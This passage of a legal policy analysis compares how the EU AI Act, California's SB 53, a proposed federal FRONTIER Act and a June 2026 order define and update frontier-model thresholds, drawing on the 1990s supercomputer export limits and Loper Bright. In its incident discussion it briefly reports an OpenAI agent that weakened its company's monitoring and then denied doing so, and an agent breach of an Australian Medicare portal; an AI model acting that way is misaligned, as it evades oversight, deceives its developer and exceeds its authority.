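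The Commission's case is much stronger if the agent ran on a model that was already for sale in Europe. The exclusion ends when a model goes on the market, and the provider then has to assess systemic risks, including risks from development, and report serious incidents. Companies often test released models, so the outcome may depend on which version was running on which day. The argument for the exclusion is fairly strong if the model had not been released, but it would protect the company only from the AI Act. The exclusion requires research to comply with other EU law, so the rules on hacking and data protection would still apply.

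SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no comparable exemption, but they define incidents differently. In California, loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 would probably not have qualified, since its direct effects were minor. California also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The case of the OpenAI agent that weakened the company's monitoring and then denied doing so might meet that description.

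The FRONTIER Act drops the condition of death or injury, so any loss of control over a frontier model would be reportable. It gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could say that an agent it switched off after an hour was never out of control.

### The supercomputer precedent

Export officials long struggled with a similar threshold. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, measuring speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An October 1995 policy let American companies sell machines without a licence to buyers in countries such as China and Russia, up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.

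Ordinary chips soon reached the export limits. By 1999 a new desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the rules, and Apple advertised this by showing the machine surrounded by tanks. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the Clinton administration repeatedly revised the limits to protect American manufacturers. Congress had slowed the process by requiring a 180-day wait before some of the increases took effect. In January 2002 the Bush administration set the limit at 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1995 civilian limit.

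Raising the MTOPS limit could not fix the problem with the measure, which rated only single machines. Buyers could connect many ordinary computers, each below the limit, and get the performance of a supercomputer. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. The Department of Commerce replaced MTOPS with a new measure in 2006.

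When officials neglected the supercomputer limit, they mainly ended up controlling machines that had become harmless, and the remedy was to raise the limit. A neglected training-compute threshold is worse in one respect, because it also misses newer AI models that need less compute, so officials may want to lower it. Like the clusters of cheap computers, distillation and inference compute produce capability that the official unit does not measure. The power to change the threshold is therefore of limited use unless officials can also change what it measures.

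### Powers to change the thresholds

| | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | When necessary; at least three months for objections |
| SB 53 | State legislature, after yearly recommendations | Up or down | First report due by 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years; 180-day wait after a final rule |
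| June 2026 order | Officials from several agencies | Up or down | None stated |

The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under a power granted in the original law. The European Parliament or the Council of member states can block the measure within three months, and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators as algorithms and hardware improve. No other public arrangement lets officials add a new kind of measure as well as set a new number. As of late July 2026, the threshold had not changed.

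California's yearly review is broader in scope but has less effect. The California Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit their purposes. It took public comments until 1 June 2026. In early December, its first report was not yet due and did not appear to have been published. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to make them. An ordinary statute passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 came into force. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen to a ninth of its original level in those two years.

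The FRONTIER Act contradicts itself on this point. It requires the under secretary to set each threshold at the level best suited to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the under secretary may only raise it. If the office raised it to 3 × 10^26 in 2029 and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 later proved dangerous, only an act of Congress could restore the old threshold.

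A compute threshold that can only rise has some appeal for a company planning a training run, because the company knows that a run below the threshold will stay below it. The sponsors could give the same assurance with fewer drawbacks by letting the under secretary lower the threshold with a year's notice.

The June order is the most flexible. Agencies "develop and maintain" the classified test and set its threshold, and the order does not require them to publish changes or invite comments. This flexibility suits a field in which one new model can make a test obsolete. It also means that a developer's next model could be covered even if it is no better at hacking than the last.

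### Courts and agency definitions

An American agency with the power to update a definition normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them, issue a final rule and then wait 30 to 60 days for it to take effect. The steps up to the final rule take several months to several years, and a White House office may spend several more months reviewing an economically important rule. If the whole process took a year and the FRONTIER Act's 180 days followed, the total would be about 18 months. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fivefold in that time.

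Agencies can skip some rulemaking steps for "good cause". In October 2023, the Commerce Department's export bureau waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the rulemaking procedure by statute or set a deadline.

Courts have become a bigger obstacle to agencies since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, that doctrine had required federal judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

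*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a case about electric motors. A federal law required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor", and in 2010 the department decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today a court might compare the two readings and choose the better one.

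The same could happen to "generality of output" in the FRONTIER Act. Suppose Commerce decided that a video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP produces general output, and its developer disagreed. The bill does not expressly ask Commerce to define the phrase, so a judge would probably decide what it means without having to defer to the department's engineers.

*Loper Bright* constrains an agency less where Congress has expressly delegated authority to it. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets the under secretary raise the thresholds and write criteria for substantial modifications, so courts should accept rules on those subjects if they stay within the text. A rule that added a parent model's compute to the total for a model distilled from it would be much harder to defend, because an express power to change a threshold does not imply a power to change what counts toward it.

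Congress could write a broader authorisation, but that carries its own risks. At present, a law that delegates rulemaking needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, an easy test to pass. Some justices want a stricter test that would require Congress to make the important policy decisions itself. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, courts already look for clear authority when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. A statute that directed Commerce to regulate "frontier models" and left the rest to the department would be open to challenge on both grounds. A safer statute would state its purpose, list the permitted measures, such as compute, test results and spending, and let the agency move between them in either direction.

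### California's criteria for a good definition

SB 53's three criteria for a definition (early determination, simplicity and outside verifiability) closely follow the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047. The table applies these criteria to the main kinds of definition.

| Definition | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? |
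|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually | Mostly, apart from disputes over what to count | With access to hardware records |
| Rank among rivals | No, it depends on their releases | Only with agreed tests | For released models |
| Skill at dangerous tasks | Only as a forecast | No | With access to the model |
| Classified test | No | Only by asking the government | No |
| Company revenue | Usually | Yes | Easily, for listed companies |
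| AI spending | Usually | Less so, because projects share staff and chips | With access to the accounts |
| Number of users | No | Fairly | Partly |

Compute and revenue do best, which helps to explain why SB 53 uses them. The *California Report* was more cautious, arguing that general measures of a developer's size were mostly a poor fit for the AI industry. Among measures of cost, it preferred compute but recommended combining it with other measures. It described risk evaluations and a model's observed effects as promising measures, despite the practical difficulties. It also advised lawmakers to ensure they could replace a measure altogether, a need that problems with the MTOPS limits had already shown.

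A definition that is simple, verifiable and can be applied early could still cover the wrong models. The statute addresses this separately by asking the department to keep "frontier model" at the frontier of AI development and "large frontier developer" limited to well-resourced companies. These aims are in tension with the three criteria, because developers can't check in advance whether their models meet the definitions that follow capability most closely.

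The five invented models suggest what the department could gain from modest changes. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would add the foreign open-weight model, and one of 10^24 would also add the distilled model. Neither would cover the biology model, which needs its own threshold. A spending test alongside the revenue test could subject the start-up to the fuller duties if its budget were large enough.

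Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the law is for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and the state checks their claims. The report lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make well. If the aim is evidence, it makes sense to cover more developers and ask less of each. A law that allows models to be shut down needs a narrower definition, or at least a narrower trigger.

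### Different rules in different places

A developer that operates worldwide has to follow several definitions at once. The giant company in the example is in the top tier nearly everywhere, so its burden is handling different forms and deadlines. The difference is larger for the foreign developer, whose model is classed as a systemic-risk model in the EU but is unregulated in California.

To reduce duplication, SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting that is equivalent to California's rules or stricter. A developer can then comply with California's rules by following the federal ones. The Department of Technology must also align its recommended definitions with any federal definition, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. It would struggle to align them with the NSA's threshold because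 it has no access to it.

Many in Congress prefer preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In June 2026, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, proposed three years of preemption. One safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

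In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) makes the best case for federal rules while opposing that draft. Federal agencies have far more staff and experience with technical rulemaking than any state. Illinois, for example, will require audits, but its law gives no agency express power to set standards for auditors, whom AI companies choose and pay. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. California's SB 53 is similarly weak, since xAI can comply by publishing a very thin safety framework. Bullock objected to the scope of the draft's preemption, which covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. No court has interpreted that phrase, and one might well apply it to more than the three state frontier laws. Bullock would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on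 the same subjects.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, comes close to that exchange because it overrides state duties on AI developers only in those three areas. But it drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent.

The bill also leaves unclear whether states could regulate models it does not cover. If California required a risk report for every model above 10^25 FLOP, the preemption clause could block that rule for the foreign open-weight model, even though no federal duty applies to it, because the clause refers to disclosures about catastrophic risks from "an AI model". But the bill elsewhere defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, and on that reading California could act. A court would have to choose between the two readings, and the number of affected models would grow because the federal threshold can only rise.

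Some of California's newest proposals might survive the FRONTIER Act. The state could not require independent testing for catastrophic risk, because auditing is one of the three areas the bill closes to states. But an emergency shutdown power does not clearly fall within those areas, which are disclosure, audits and incident reports. The bill makes its own emergency orders the only way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but that limit applies only to federal officials. Read literally, the bill could stop California from asking developers about their risks while still letting it shut down their models. A court might still find that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal scheme.

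The exclusivity rule responds to episodes like that of June 2026, when Commerce used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 out of public use. Bullock points out that those powers were never designed for AI models and gave the company no due process. Under the bill, officials with the same worry would have to issue a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days at most, and then justify a final order, which lasts 90 days unless renewed. They could still avoid this procedure by giving a reason less serious than imminent catastrophe. The emergency power also applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP, so it would not cover an equally dangerous successor that the start-up's engineers found a way to train with half the compute.
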